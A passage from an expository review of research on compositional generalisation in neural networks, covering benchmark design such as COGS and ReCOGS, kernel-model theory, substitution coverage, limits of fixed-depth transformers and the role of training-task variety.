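Notation can also make a test too easy. If variables are numbered by word position, a network can rely on word order instead of tracking which person or thing each variable refers to. The ReCOGS dataset numbers variables randomly and accepts any answer that matches after consistent renaming, with the clauses in any order. For example, `table(46) AND sturdy(46)` matches `table(1) AND sturdy(1)`, but `table(46) AND sturdy(7)` does not, because it describes two things. Networks did worse with random numbers than with the original numbering. On prepositional phrases in subjects, the LSTM averaged 13.4 per cent and the transformer 4.5 per cent, up from zero.

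An earlier attempt to simplify COGS removed variables altogether, and scores went up. But Wu and colleagues point out that the simplified representation of "A zebra needs to walk" means that a zebra needs a zebra, possibly a different one, to walk. Some of the improvement came from dropping a hard part of the task.

### Can the training data support the answer?

A learner that has seen phrases like "on the plate" modify only objects might reasonably conclude that they cannot modify subjects. Languages do have similar restrictions. English, for example, allows "him" as an object but not as a subject. If the training data fit both this restriction and the general rule the test designers intended, a score of zero may mean only that the network learned the restriction.

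Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, define a split between training and test data as fair if a very simple learner would get every test example right. This learner knows the tree structure of each example and keeps a lookup table for every step in the tree. During training, it receives the correct value at each step and stores it.

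Their smallest example uses "if A then B", which is false only when A is true and B is false. It also has "not", which flips a truth value, and an operator here called "same", which leaves it alone. There are eight possible sentences, and four are enough for training:

| Training sentence | Inner step | Outer step |
|---|---|---|
| if true then same(false) | same(false) = false | if true then false = false |
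| if true then not(false) | not(false) = true | if true then true = true |
| if false then not(true) | not(true) = false | if false then false = true |
| if false then same(true) | same(true) = true | if false then true = true |

The tables are now complete. Given the new sentence "if true then not(true)", the learner looks up not(true), gets false, then looks up "if true then false" and answers false. Without the third sentence, its tables would have no entry for not(true).

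A fair task can still be hard for networks. Geiger and colleagues built one from pairs of sentences such as "every tall kid happily kicks every rock", in which the network decides whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. They trained the networks on 500,000 pairs and supplied the values of the intermediate steps. Four standard networks scored between 47 and 54 per cent, while two with the right tree structure built in scored 80 and 90 per cent. The lookup learner solves the task perfectly from the same data, so missing information cannot explain the networks' errors.

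In COGS, only the lexical cases meet this standard, at least in spirit, since "hedgehog" as an object has the same form of meaning as other nouns in that position. All three structural cases fail it, as Moisio and colleagues note. For example, the lookup learner has no entry for a verb phrase whose subject contains a prepositional phrase.

Two results from 2026 also trace the gap to the training data. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) describes a check that trains no network. It collects the sentence patterns and word uses in the COGS training set, treats certain positions and words as interchangeable, and computes which test sentences are covered as a result. It covers lexical cases, including the five in which a word had appeared only on its own. The remaining gap comes mainly from sentence structures with no support in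 training. Wei's parser shows the same split. On COGS it predicted the grammatical types correctly for every sentence in all 18 lexical cases but, as on SLOG, for none with a prepositional phrase in the subject. Wei attributes this failure to the training set, which has no sentence with a modified noun phrase to the left of the verb.

Moisio and colleagues summarise a stronger version of the fairness objection, published in 2025, whose supporters argue that the subject case is not a well-posed problem. These critics showed that a lexical test gets harder when the test word stops behaving like others in its class, that the structural test gets easier when some of its sentences are added to training, and that language models that have already seen such subjects have no trouble. Moisio and colleagues reply that these results show only that these structural cases are harder than these lexical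 ones.

Moisio and colleagues also think the lookup standard is too strict. It is clearly sufficient for a fair test, but Geiger and colleagues also call it a minimal requirement, and as a requirement it would rule out structural generalisation altogether. People do generalise to new structures. Moisio and colleagues give the example of a sentence whose subject is a clause of more than thirty words, which readers can follow even though they have probably never met that structure in that position. Accuracy on the subject case in COGS also rose from about 2 to 92 per cent when they added extra kinds of noun phrase, none of them a prepositional phrase in a subject.

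That last result settles part of the dispute, because it shows that a transformer can learn to handle the new structure without seeing it in that position. The lookup standard is therefore not necessary. But the transformer needed different training data to do this, and the human reader of the hedgehog sentence has also met many kinds of noun phrase, so neither case shows that the original COGS training set is enough for any learner. The original score of zero is weak evidence for the claim in the title of *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*.

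The architecture does not rule out a solution either. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (Bruns, 2025) shows that a hand-written program can solve the structural cases. The program is written in a language whose operations match those of a transformer. Like the proof by Redhardt and colleagues, this result does not establish whether training would find suitable weights.

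### New combinations with familiar answers

Scores can be too high when a sequence of steps that the model didn't see in training does the same thing as one it did see. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, call two sequences of modules composition equivalent if they give the same output for every input in a chosen set.

Take three functions on strings. "Filter" keeps only the vowels, "sort" puts the letters in alphabetical order, and "mode" returns the most frequent letter. Applied from left to right, they give:

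| Sequence | On "banana" | On "pepper" |
|---|---|---|
| sort, mode, filter | aaabnn, a, a | eepppr, p, nothing |
| mode, filter, sort | a, a, a | p, nothing, nothing |
| filter, sort, mode | aaa, aaa, a | ee, ee, e |

The first two sequences give the same output for every string, because sorting never changes which letter is the most frequent. The third also gives that output whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel, as in "banana", but gives a different one for "pepper". If the first sequence is in the training set and the second is in the test set, a network can answer correctly without separate mechanisms for the three parts, by treating both sequences as one function, "return the most frequent letter if it is a vowel".

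The degree of shared equivalence is the share of test sequences that have at least one equivalent in training. If 30 of 100 test sequences do, the degree is 0.3, and the other 70 compute functions that do not appear in training. A measure such as CFQ's compound divergence cannot detect these equivalences because it compares how often combinations occur, not what they compute.

Pruthi and colleagues also measure module coverage, in two ways. The position-wise measure compares how often each module appears at a given position. If *p* is a module's share of that position in the test and *q* its share in training, the shift at that position is the sum over all modules of

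`p × log(p / q)`

and the measure is the average over positions. Suppose "sort" comes first in 90 per cent of test sequences but 10 per cent of training sequences, and "filter" comes first in the rest. The sum for the first position is 0.9 × log(9) + 0.1 × log(1/9), or about 1.76 with natural logarithms. Equal shares would give 0. If "sort" never came first in training, the value would be infinite. The pair-wise measure applies the same formula to neighbours, such as "sort" directly followed by "mode", wherever in the sequence they occur.

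Pruthi and colleagues ran the experiments with small GPT-2-style transformers on two sets of six functions. The diverse set has filter, sort, mode, a function that shifts each letter one place along the alphabet, and two that combine a pair of strings. It contains many equivalences, meaning different sequences of functions that compute the same thing. In the uniform set, each function replaces every letter with another according to its own random table, so equivalences almost never occur, and a check on 1,000 strings found none. The inputs were strings of six different letters. Direct models were trained only on the final output, while step-by-step models were also trained on the result after each function.

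On the uniform set, direct models got every new sequence of two to six functions wrong, although they handled new strings well for sequences in their training data. Pruthi and colleagues then padded the sequences with a function that does nothing. Moving this function doesn't change the result, so most test sequences now had an equivalent in the training data, and direct models became nearly perfect. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect with or without the padding.

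For the diverse set, Pruthi and colleagues built splits with a controlled degree of shared equivalence. The direct models' accuracy on sequences of six functions was:

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 6.2 |
| 50 | 10.0 |
| 60 | 22.0 |
| 70 | 44.9 |
| 100 | 78.2 |

Gemma 3 1B, a small pretrained language model, showed the same trend after further training on the task. But training on one equivalent sequence is not always enough. In the padded uniform set, each group had seven equivalent sequences, and direct models needed to train on four or five of them before they could handle the others.

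The results on the diverse set depend on a loose definition of equivalence. Pruthi and colleagues linked two sequences if their outputs matched on at least 1 per cent of strings, and treated all sequences connected by such links as one group. In a separate comparison, the split with no shared groups gave 4 per cent accuracy under this rule but 84 per cent when a link required 95 per cent agreement, because partly equivalent sequences could then appear in both training and test sets. The loose rule prevents this, but it may also make the two sets differ in other ways, such as which functions usually come last. The uniform set gives cleaner evidence because its equivalences are exact.

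Step-by-step models did well on sequences about as long as those they had trained on, but worse on other lengths, where modules appear in different positions and next to different neighbours. When Pruthi and colleagues deliberately changed position-wise coverage, accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model as the shift grew. Their method also reduced the number of distinct training sequences, from 360 to 50 at the extreme. After they corrected for this, the effect of the shift was smaller but still significant on the diverse set, and almost unchanged on the uniform set.

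Equivalences also led step-by-step models to take shortcuts. On the diverse set, these models often gave a correct final answer after incorrect intermediate results, which scoring only the final answer would not reveal. On the uniform set, accuracy was the same for intermediate results and final answers.

The last experiment uses real code instead of strings. Llama 3 8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024, had to predict the outputs of programs from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that includes several solutions to the same programming problem. These solutions may be written quite differently but compute the same function. Pruthi and colleagues picked nine functions with six programs each, then trained the model further on data that included four of the six programs for none, five or all nine of the functions. The total was always 100,000 examples. Accuracy rose substantially as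 more functions had solutions in the training data. With none included, it improved only slightly over the original model. Replacing function names with random strings made no difference, so the model was not just matching names to answers.

Recognising that unfamiliar code does a familiar job is useful, but it is different from working out a new function from known steps. The evidence is less conclusive than in the string experiments, because real programs differ in length, structure and the libraries they use, and a few functions improved with no equivalent in training. Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only cause.

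### What a sound test needs

Researchers need a validation set of new combinations, separate from the test set, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. Csordás and colleagues suggest making it easier than the test, for example with answers longer than those in training but shorter than those in the test. They also recommend basing these choices on accuracy rather than loss. On CFQ and COGS, loss can rise while accuracy improves, because the loss on wrong answers grows faster than the loss on right ones shrinks. Researchers also need several runs, since Kim and Linzen's scores had standard deviations of 6 to 8 percentage points between runs.

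Scoring should accept every answer with the right meaning, and repeating the test in a second notation with the same meaning can show whether the result depends on the notation. Before training any network, the designer can run a lookup learner on the split. If the lookup learner fails, the test may still be worth using, but the designer should then compare a network's low score with the scores of people or other learners given the same examples.

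The designer can guard against inflated scores by running all the sequences on many inputs, grouping those that give the same outputs, and reporting accuracy separately for functions with no equivalent in training. The designer should also report both coverage measures with the score. Tests of new lengths should be separate from tests of new orders and should not use padding that does nothing. If a model writes out its steps, those should be graded too.

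Even a careful benchmark covers only a sample of the possible tasks. Moisio and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison in which different benchmarks designed to measure compositional generalisation ranked the same models differently. A claim about composition in general therefore needs results from several benchmarks.

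## Why can a network fit its training data without learning the parts?

The networks that Geiger and colleagues tested had everything they needed to work out the right answers but still got many wrong. Researchers have developed three detailed mathematical explanations for such failures. They concern how training divides credit between parts and whole combinations, how much evidence the data give that two fragments are interchangeable, and how much a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute.

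### Networks that add up what they have seen

*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) studies kernel models, which are simple enough to solve exactly. A kernel model turns its input into a long list of features by a fixed rule, for example by passing it through a network whose random weights never change. Training adjusts only the last step, which turns the features into an answer. Neural networks that are very wide or start with large weights behave almost the same way, because their features hardly change during training.

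A kernel model's answer to an input *x* is a weighted sum of the similarities between *x* and the training inputs:

`f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + ...`

Here K measures how similar the features of two inputs are, and training determines the numbers *a*. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share. A red circle is then equally similar to a red square and a blue circle, and less similar to a blue square. Red is no closer to orange than to blue, so the model can only succeed on new inputs by recombining parts.

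Suppose the model has to answer for a red circle after training on other red things and other circles. Every training input shares the colour, the shape or neither. The sum therefore splits into a constant, a total from the red examples and a total from the circles. The total for red is the same whatever the shape, so the answer for any unseen pair has the form

`f(colour, shape) = f₁(colour) + f₂(shape)`

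with the constant absorbed into either term. For a pair that was in training there is one more term, f₁₂(colour, shape), which belongs to that pair alone. This extra term lets the model fit any training answers whatever, but it is no use for a new pair. With more than two parts, the model adds up a value for every part and every combination of parts that occurred in training.

Such a model can handle a new pair if the right answer is a sum. It cannot handle exclusive-or, where the answer depends on whether two parts belong to the same class. In the table below, rows are first parts, columns are second parts, and the answer is +1 for the same class and −1 for different classes. The model trains on five of the nine pairs and is tested on the other four.

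| | q | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| a | +1 | test: +1 | test: −1 |
| b | −1 | test: −1 | test: +1 |

A learner that looks for two classes can put p, a, q and c in one and b and d in the other, so b and d match. A model that only adds values gets three test pairs right but gets the pair b and d wrong. Going from row p to row b lowers its answer by 2 in column q, so it must also lower its answer by 2 in column d, from −1 to −3.

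No other choice of values would produce exclusive-or, because in any table of sums, (a, c) plus (b, d) equals (a, d) plus (b, c). Exclusive-or requires the first total to be positive and the second to be negative. An answer of −3 for (b, d) would be correct if the task were addition, with p, a, q and c worth 0.5 each and b and d worth −1.5 each. The five training answers fit both rules, and the kernel model always generalises by the additive one.

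Transitive equivalence has the same structure as exclusive-or. The task is to infer that A goes with C after training on examples in which A goes with B and B goes with C. Kernel models fail at this, but they can infer A > C from A > B and B > C. An ordering needs only a rank for each item, and the difference between two ranks is a sum of two values that each depend on one item.

### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

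Even when addition is the right rule, a kernel model can apply it badly. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, each part stands for a number from −4 to 4 and the answer is the sum. Training includes every pair that contains a 0, such as 3 with 0 and 0 with 2. The test includes 3 with 2.

A network can get the answer to the training pair (3, 0) from the value of the part 3 or from the value of the whole pair. Gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, so it tends to spread an answer over all the available features. For instance, producing 4 as 2 + 2 gives a sum of 2² + 2² = 8, while producing it from a single feature gives 4² = 16.

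The network divides the answer between the parts and the pair according to salience, the share of the representation that encodes each one. If each single part has a salience of 0.4, the pair has the remaining 0.2. The part 3 then gets two thirds of the answer, or 2, and the pair gets 1. Likewise, the part 2 gets 1.33. For the new pair (3, 2), the model outputs 3.33 instead of 5 because the share stored with the training pairs is missing. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

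In general, the model multiplies the correct sum by

`ps / (1 + (p − 2)s)`

where *s* is the salience of one part and *p* is how many numbers appear in training with every possible partner. In the example only 0 does, so *p* is 1 and the factor is 0.67. With four such numbers it rises to 0.89, because four examples now strengthen the value of the part 3 while each pair still has only one. The factor reaches 1 when pairs have no salience at all, but then the model cannot fit exclusive-or even on its training data.

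Memorisation can sometimes help a model generalise. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proves, for a simple linear model, that memorising rare examples can improve answers on new combinations if the model can compose. Experiments with small nonlinear networks suggest the same.

Shortcut bias arises when one part happens to predict most of the training answers. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's task, each input has a context and two features. In context 1 the first feature determines whether the answer is category 1 or 2, and in context 2 the second feature does. Each feature has six values, three for each category. The hardest version leaves out all cases in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1.

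A kernel model could solve this task, because every context has appeared with every feature and only the pairs of features are new. But a simpler guess, "category 1 in context 1, category 2 in context 2", is also right for two thirds of the training data. The model can fit the training data by using this guess and memorising the exceptions. The guess is always wrong on the test cases, so a model that relies on it scores zero. When the training set leaves out only four of the nine feature pairs, the guess is right just 9 times in 16, and far more models learn the intended rule.

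### How far real networks follow the theory

Lippl and Stachenfeld also trained ordinary image networks, adjusting all their weights, on inputs made from two or more pictures. They used convolutional networks for handwritten digits, and residual networks (deep convolutional networks with connections that skip layers) and vision transformers for photographs. A formula that adds up values for the parts and combinations seen in training predicted the networks' answers to new combinations well. The networks' answers to new sums were too small by a roughly constant factor, and the shortfall was smaller when each part had been paired with more others in training. On the context task, the networks did better than chance on the easier versions and worse than chance on the hardest, as expected if they used the shortcut.

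The errors match the predicted pattern more closely than the predicted size. The convolutional networks' features changed substantially during training, so they were not kernel models, and the amount of shrinkage did not follow the formula exactly. In another experiment, simple layered networks trained on pairs containing −4 or 4 got the new sums in between exactly right, although the formula predicts some shrinkage.

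The clearest exception is transitive equivalence, which networks solved when they started with very small weights and so changed their features a great deal. Each unit ended up with identical weights for equivalent items, so whatever it learned about one item also applied to the other. A convolutional network failed when the two digits overlapped completely but improved as they moved apart. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports a similar contrast in networks that judge whether two symbols are the same. The strict limit to adding therefore applies to networks whose features stay nearly fixed, while memorisation leak and shortcut bias also affect networks whose features change.

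Fine-tuning (training a pretrained model further on a new task) often changes the model's weights only slightly, so the kernel theory may fit better there. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) extends the theory to orderings with an exception. For example, a model learns A > B > C, then a loop in which C > D, D > E and E > C, then E > F > G. It should remember the loop and still infer that B > F.

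For a new pair, the kernel model's answer is the difference between two ranks. For a training pair, it is

`m × (correct answer) + (1 − m) × (difference in ranks)`

where *m* lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the salience of whole pairs. If pairs have no salience, *m* is 0 and the model cannot learn the loop, because no ranking contains one. If only pairs have salience, the model is a lookup table and can infer nothing new. Between these extremes it can do both, but the exception distorts the ranks. Within the loop they usually run backwards, which can lift F above B. Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned pretrained language models on orderings of this kind and found that they followed the transitive rule but also made the sorts of systematic mistakes the theory predicts.

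### Swapping fragments that behave alike

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, start from the training data instead of the weights. They ask what a learner could achieve if it could only swap fragments that have had the same effect in training. In their main task, the input is three symbols and the answer is f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃). The function f₁ turns the first two symbols into an intermediate result, and f₂ combines that result with the third. The training data do not include the intermediate result, whereas Geiger and colleagues' lookup learner received the value at every step.

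Here is a small training set. The row gives an input's first two symbols, the column gives its third, and a question mark means that the input is missing from training.

| First two symbols | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| C D | 3 | 7 | ? |
| E F | 3 | ? | ? |
| G H | 2 | ? | ? |

Two fragments are functionally equivalent at strength *k* if they share at least *k* contexts in the training data and give the same answer in every context they share. "A B" and "C D" give the same answers with P and with Q, so they are equivalent at strength 2, and a learner can swap one for the other and answer 5 for "C D R". "E F" shares only one context with "A B", so filling in the rest of its row means relying on a single match. "G H" gives a different answer from the others with P, so nothing in the table supports an answer for "G H Q".

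In what Chang and colleagues call the substitution graph, each point is a possible input, and a line joins two inputs that differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. An input has substitution coverage (they write *k*-coverage) if some path of swaps connects it to a training example. Coverage depends only on the dataset, so one can compute it before training a network.

A single shared context is weak evidence because two fragments can agree in it by chance. With 50 equally likely answers, two fragments with different intermediate results will agree in a given context about one time in 50, and in two given contexts only about one time in 2,500.

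Chang and colleagues tested this with 50 symbols and two randomly generated functions, which left no other regularities for a network to use. They trained GPT-2 transformers from scratch and tested them on new combinations of steps, each of which had occurred in training. With 5,000 training examples, every test input already had coverage at strength 1, so a learner that relied on single matches would have scored 100 per cent.

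The networks needed more evidence than that. With 10,000 examples, they were more accurate on test inputs with stronger evidence. Accuracy on inputs with weak evidence improved late or remained poor even after 50,000 passes through the data, and accuracy on inputs outside coverage stayed at chance, about 2 per cent. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) gives a related account of timing, in which a composed relation can become available only after the network has learned the relations that make it up.

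In networks that had learned the task, the internal vectors for fragments with the same intermediate result clustered, more tightly where the evidence was stronger. The vectors for inputs outside coverage did not cluster. Chang and colleagues also altered the internal activity directly and found that the clusters affected the answers.

### How much data swapping needs

Chang and colleagues proved how many training examples a swapping learner needs before it can handle every new combination of familiar steps. For *n* symbols, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the number grows as

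`n^(2.5 − 0.5/k)`

The exponent is 2 if one shared context is enough and 2.25 if the learner needs two, and it approaches 2.5 as the number needed grows. For comparison, the tables that define the two functions have 2*n*² entries in total.

For GPT-2 networks with 68 million, 96 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the measured exponents were 2.13, 2.26 and 2.28. At 2.26, doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data required by about 4.8, although the function tables become only four times as large. Making the network more than 20 times larger therefore did not reduce the growth in data needed on this task, though Redhardt and colleagues found that scale can help on other families of tasks. The exponent for Mamba, a network that uses a running state instead of attention to carry information forward, also fell within the predicted range.

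Some tasks remain hard even with almost complete data. Suppose x₂ affects the answer both through the intermediate result and directly, so that the answer is f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₂, x₃). "A B" and "C D" may have the same intermediate result, but f₂ also receives B in one case and D in the other, so the final answers can differ. Fragments with the same intermediate result are sure to behave alike only if they also share a second symbol, as "A B" and "E B" do. The evidence therefore splits into groups, one for each second symbol. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity.

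GPT-2 failed to master this task even when its training data included 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations of familiar steps. Neither the 1.5-billion-parameter network nor Mamba solved it. One GPT-2 network reached 96 per cent after 36,000 passes through the data, but it had formed a separate representation of each intermediate result for each second symbol, rather than a single one.

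Training networks to write the intermediate result before the answer reduces the data they need. For chains of three functions, the exponent fell from 2.58 to 1.76. Chains of two, three and five functions then needed similar amounts of data, because each written step applies only one function. Path ambiguity became less severe but persisted. The networks were more accurate but still imperfect, and their internal vectors still depended partly on the second symbol. Writing the result down does not prove that "A B" and "C D" can be swapped in the next step, because that step still depends on B or D.

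Coverage limits only learners that rely on swapping. Chang and colleagues describe two other ways to reach a correct answer, both of which they deliberately ruled out by using random functions. A network could use a general property of a function, such as a + b = b + a, or apply the same operation in several places. A network that succeeds outside coverage must be using something of this kind.

Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues, in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), found that networks can fail to reuse skills they have learned. They trained LLaMA-style transformers from scratch on a task that involves following links between words and writing down each word's neighbour. The same networks also trained on simpler tasks that together covered every operation required, and learned all of them perfectly. The full task still took about a million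 examples, roughly ten times as many as all the simpler tasks combined. Networks trained on the full task alone did about as well, so practice on the simpler tasks brought no significant benefit. Each example began with a label identifying its task. One possible reason for the result, based on substitution coverage, is that examples with different labels provide few shared contexts in which to learn that an operation is the same across tasks.

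### How much a fixed number of layers can compute

The explanations so far concern the weights that training finds, but a network might also lack the capacity for the task whatever its weights. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) considers a prompt that lists everyone's mother, then everyone's profession, and ends with a question such as "What is the profession of John's mother?"

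Their proof uses an example with three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but cannot talk to each other. Grace tells him that John's mother is Helen. Faye does not know that he needs Helen's profession, so her message has to cover everyone on her list. With *n* people and *n* possible professions there are *n*ⁿ possible lists, and telling them apart takes *n* log₂ *n* bits. If Faye's message is shorter, at least two lists produce the same message, and Xavier cannot tell which is correct.

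A single attention layer is in Xavier's position. At the word where the answer must appear, each of its *H* attention heads (separate attention operations that run side by side) computes a weighted average over the prompt. The words in Faye's list contribute only *d* totals to the average and one more to the number it is divided by. If each number has *p* bits, her whole message is *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits. The layer therefore cannot answer reliably when

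`H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n`

For a layer with 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the message has 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits, which becomes too small at about 1,220 people. Peng and colleagues also proved that the error rate is at least the shortfall in bits divided by 3*n* log₂ *n*. For 2,000 people and randomly chosen lists, this layer must be wrong at least 14 per cent of the time.

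The theorem applies to one layer. With two layers, the first can bring "Helen" to the position of the question and the second can look up her profession. The limit is on how much information can reach one position in one step, so it is not specific to composition. Peng and colleagues point out that the same proof covers a single lookup, such as "Where was Einstein born?", if the answer must appear at a word that does not itself identify Einstein. The theorem also concerns facts listed in the prompt, not facts that a language model has stored in its weights. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the one-layer argument to state-space models, the family that includes Mamba.

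Peng and colleagues give a different argument for transformers with any fixed number of layers. The computation of such a network can be done with working memory that grows only as the logarithm of the prompt length. Under a widely accepted but unproven conjecture, that is too little memory to solve some problems, such as deciding whether a chain of permitted steps leads from a starting point to a goal. The result holds only for prompts above a certain length, which the theory does not determine.

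Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, gave a proof that no longer needs a conjecture. They studied chains of *L* functions that the prompt lists in the reverse of the order in which the model must apply them. An *L*-layer transformer of the kind usually used for language models, in which each word can draw only on earlier words, cannot solve these chains unless it is large relative to the prompt. A very small transformer with *L* + 1 layers can solve them, and so can a single-layer transformer that writes out its steps.

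However, the proof covers very few practical cases. It requires *Hdp* to be at most the prompt length raised to the power 2^(−4*L*), which is the 256th root for two layers. The layer in the example above has an *Hdp* of 12,288, so the theorem would apply to a two-layer network of that size only for prompts of at least about 10^1047 words. It shows that an extra layer can make a difference in principle, but it does not explain why any existing model fails.

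### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations predict different failures and suggest different remedies:

| Explanation | Failures to expect | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up values | sums that are too small, guesses based on one part, failure on exclusive-or | more partners for each part, features that change during training |
| Swapping fragments | errors on fragments with few shared contexts, and on symbols that act by two paths | more shared contexts, and to some extent written steps |
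| Fixed number of layers | errors on long chains or large sets of facts, whatever the training data | more layers or written steps |

The first two accounts conflict on the addition task. The pairs (3, 0) and (2, 0) have different answers, so 3 and 2 are never interchangeable. No swap turns a training pair into (3, 2), so a learner that relied on swapping would have no basis for an answer. Yet image networks get such sums roughly right, with the shrinkage that the kernel theory predicts.

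For exclusive-or, swapping can be a better guide than the kernel model. If we add a row r to the earlier table, with −1 under q and +1 under d, then b and r agree under q, so a swap gives the correct answer of +1 for (b, d). The other three test pairs also have coverage. The kernel model still cannot get all four right, because the argument about sums still applies. Networks that change their features do solve transitive equivalence, so swapping better describes what they can achieve there.

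The accounts also differ over depth. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory, deeper networks with random weights give more salience to whole combinations, and in the limit of infinite depth the most common kind of network becomes a lookup table. Adding layers to their convolutional networks did make them less accurate on new sums. But Chen and colleagues prove that long chains of lookups require extra layers. Both results can be true, because adding two numbers does not require a chain of lookups.

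A shortage of layers is unlikely to have caused the failures that Chang and colleagues observed on chains of two functions. Their eight-layer GPT-2 generalised poorly from smaller training sets but succeeded when trained on about 20,000 examples. If it had lacked the layers to compute the answer, more examples of the same kind could not have helped.

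## Which training data lead a network to recombine?

Extra examples helped Chang and colleagues' networks because each one was also a new combination, which gave the networks more shared contexts to learn from. A training set can also grow without becoming more varied, as when someone adds a thousand pictures of red squares to a set that already has plenty. In experiments that separate the effects of size and variety, variety matters far more.

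### More tasks and larger networks

Redhardt and colleagues use the name hyperteacher for the source of their main family of tasks, the small networks with blended weights. Each small network has 16 inputs, 16 hidden units and 16 outputs, and Θ stands for a module's grid of weights. If a task uses modules 2, 5 and 9 at strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.7, the correct answer to an input *x* is

`y = Ω ReLU((0.5 Θ₂ + 1.0 Θ₅ + 0.7 Θ₉) x)`

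ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Ω is a fixed matrix, shared by every task, that turns the hidden units into outputs. Because ReLU comes after the sum, a learner cannot get the right answer by computing each module's output separately and adding the results.

The learner is a multilayer perceptron, usually with four hidden layers of 1,024 units. It receives *x* and a description of the task, and no part of the network is assigned to a module in advance. Redhardt and colleagues trained it on some of the combinations and tested it on the rest.

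Networks did better on the held-out combinations as the number of training tasks grew, and it mattered little whether the extra tasks came from adding modules, allowing more modules per task or holding out a smaller share of the combinations. The number of training tasks needed for success grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so larger task families needed a smaller share of their combinations in training.

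With enough training tasks, wider and deeper networks did better too, even though a larger network has more room to memorise each task separately. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than multilayer perceptrons. The same pattern appeared with a harder hyperteacher that had three hidden layers, and in a different family of tasks, where the learner had to choose good moves in a grid world for new mixtures of preferences.

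The form of the task description made little difference if the network was large enough. When each task combined up to three of 16 modules, the networks' predictions explained essentially all the variation in the correct answers if the description was the list of strengths or a sentence naming the modules. They still explained 97 per cent when the only description was a set of worked examples.

In all these experiments, only the number of distinct tasks grew, since each task already had unlimited inputs. The results therefore do not show that more examples of the same tasks would help.

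### What the theorem proves

The proof constructs a multilayer perceptron that can handle every combination. The first layer blends the chosen grids. Each cell of the blended grid is a sum of strengths, each multiplied by a fixed number, which is what a layer of units computes. The next layers multiply each blended cell by the matching input, and the last layers add up the products and apply ReLU and Ω.

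Multiplication is the hard step, because the units can only add and apply ReLU. The construction uses the identity

`ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²) / 4`

which reduces multiplying to squaring. ReLU units can then approximate the curve of a square with short straight lines. Ten times as many lines make the error a hundred times smaller.

A 16-by-16 grid needs 256 products however many modules there are. Only the blending grows with the number of modules, *M*, so for a maximum error ε the number of units grows in proportion to

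`M + 1/√ε`

Redhardt and colleagues suggest that training tends to find simple solutions, so adding modules would increasingly favour the compositional solution over memorising. Their experiments fit this idea, but their theorem shows only that a solution exists.

### When the training set leaves the answer open

No learner can recover a module that never appears in training. But a training set can include every module and still leave the answers to new combinations undetermined. For example, with four modules, the training tasks might combine A with B and C with D but never mix the two pairs.

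A small invented example shows the problem. The task network has two hidden units, and its answer is the sum of their outputs after ReLU. For an input of 1, each module adds these amounts to the two units:

| Module | Hyperteacher 1 | Hyperteacher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −2 | 2, −2 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| D | 0, 2 | 2, 0 |

The two hyperteachers are the same except that the two units within C, and the two within D, are swapped. In both hyperteachers, A with B gives totals of 3 and −2, so the answer is 3, and C with D gives totals of 1 and 1, so the answer is 2. They also give the same answer for these pairs at every other input and strength, because swapping the units in both modules of a pair does not change the sum.

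The two hyperteachers give different results for A with C. In hyperteacher 1 the totals are 3 and −3, which gives 3, while in hyperteacher 2 they are 1 and −1, which gives 1. A learner that fits the training data perfectly has no basis for choosing between them, and more examples of the same pairs would not help. A single training task that combined A with C would be enough to distinguish them.

A training set has connected support if its modules cannot be divided into two groups that never appear together. Schug and colleagues showed in 2024 that learners built from modules need connected support to be guaranteed to succeed. Redhardt and colleagues extended this result to learners of any design, because two different hyperteachers can produce identical training data when the support is disconnected. In their experiments with 16 modules, networks generalised worse when the training data left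 out one module or split the modules into two groups that never mixed.

They also tested uneven training sets. In one, every task included at least one of a few popular modules, which did not hurt performance. In another, some modules appeared in only one training task each, with rare exceptions, and performance dropped noticeably. Modules can therefore appear at unequal frequencies, as long as each appears often enough.

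Redhardt and colleagues explain that a network can easily memorise a rarely seen module. The explanation is similar in Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel theory, where a model stores more of a part's answer with whole combinations when the part has few partners. However, a module that appears in only one task also gets fewer examples than the others, so the experiment does not separate the effect of few partners from that of few examples.

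### Type diversity

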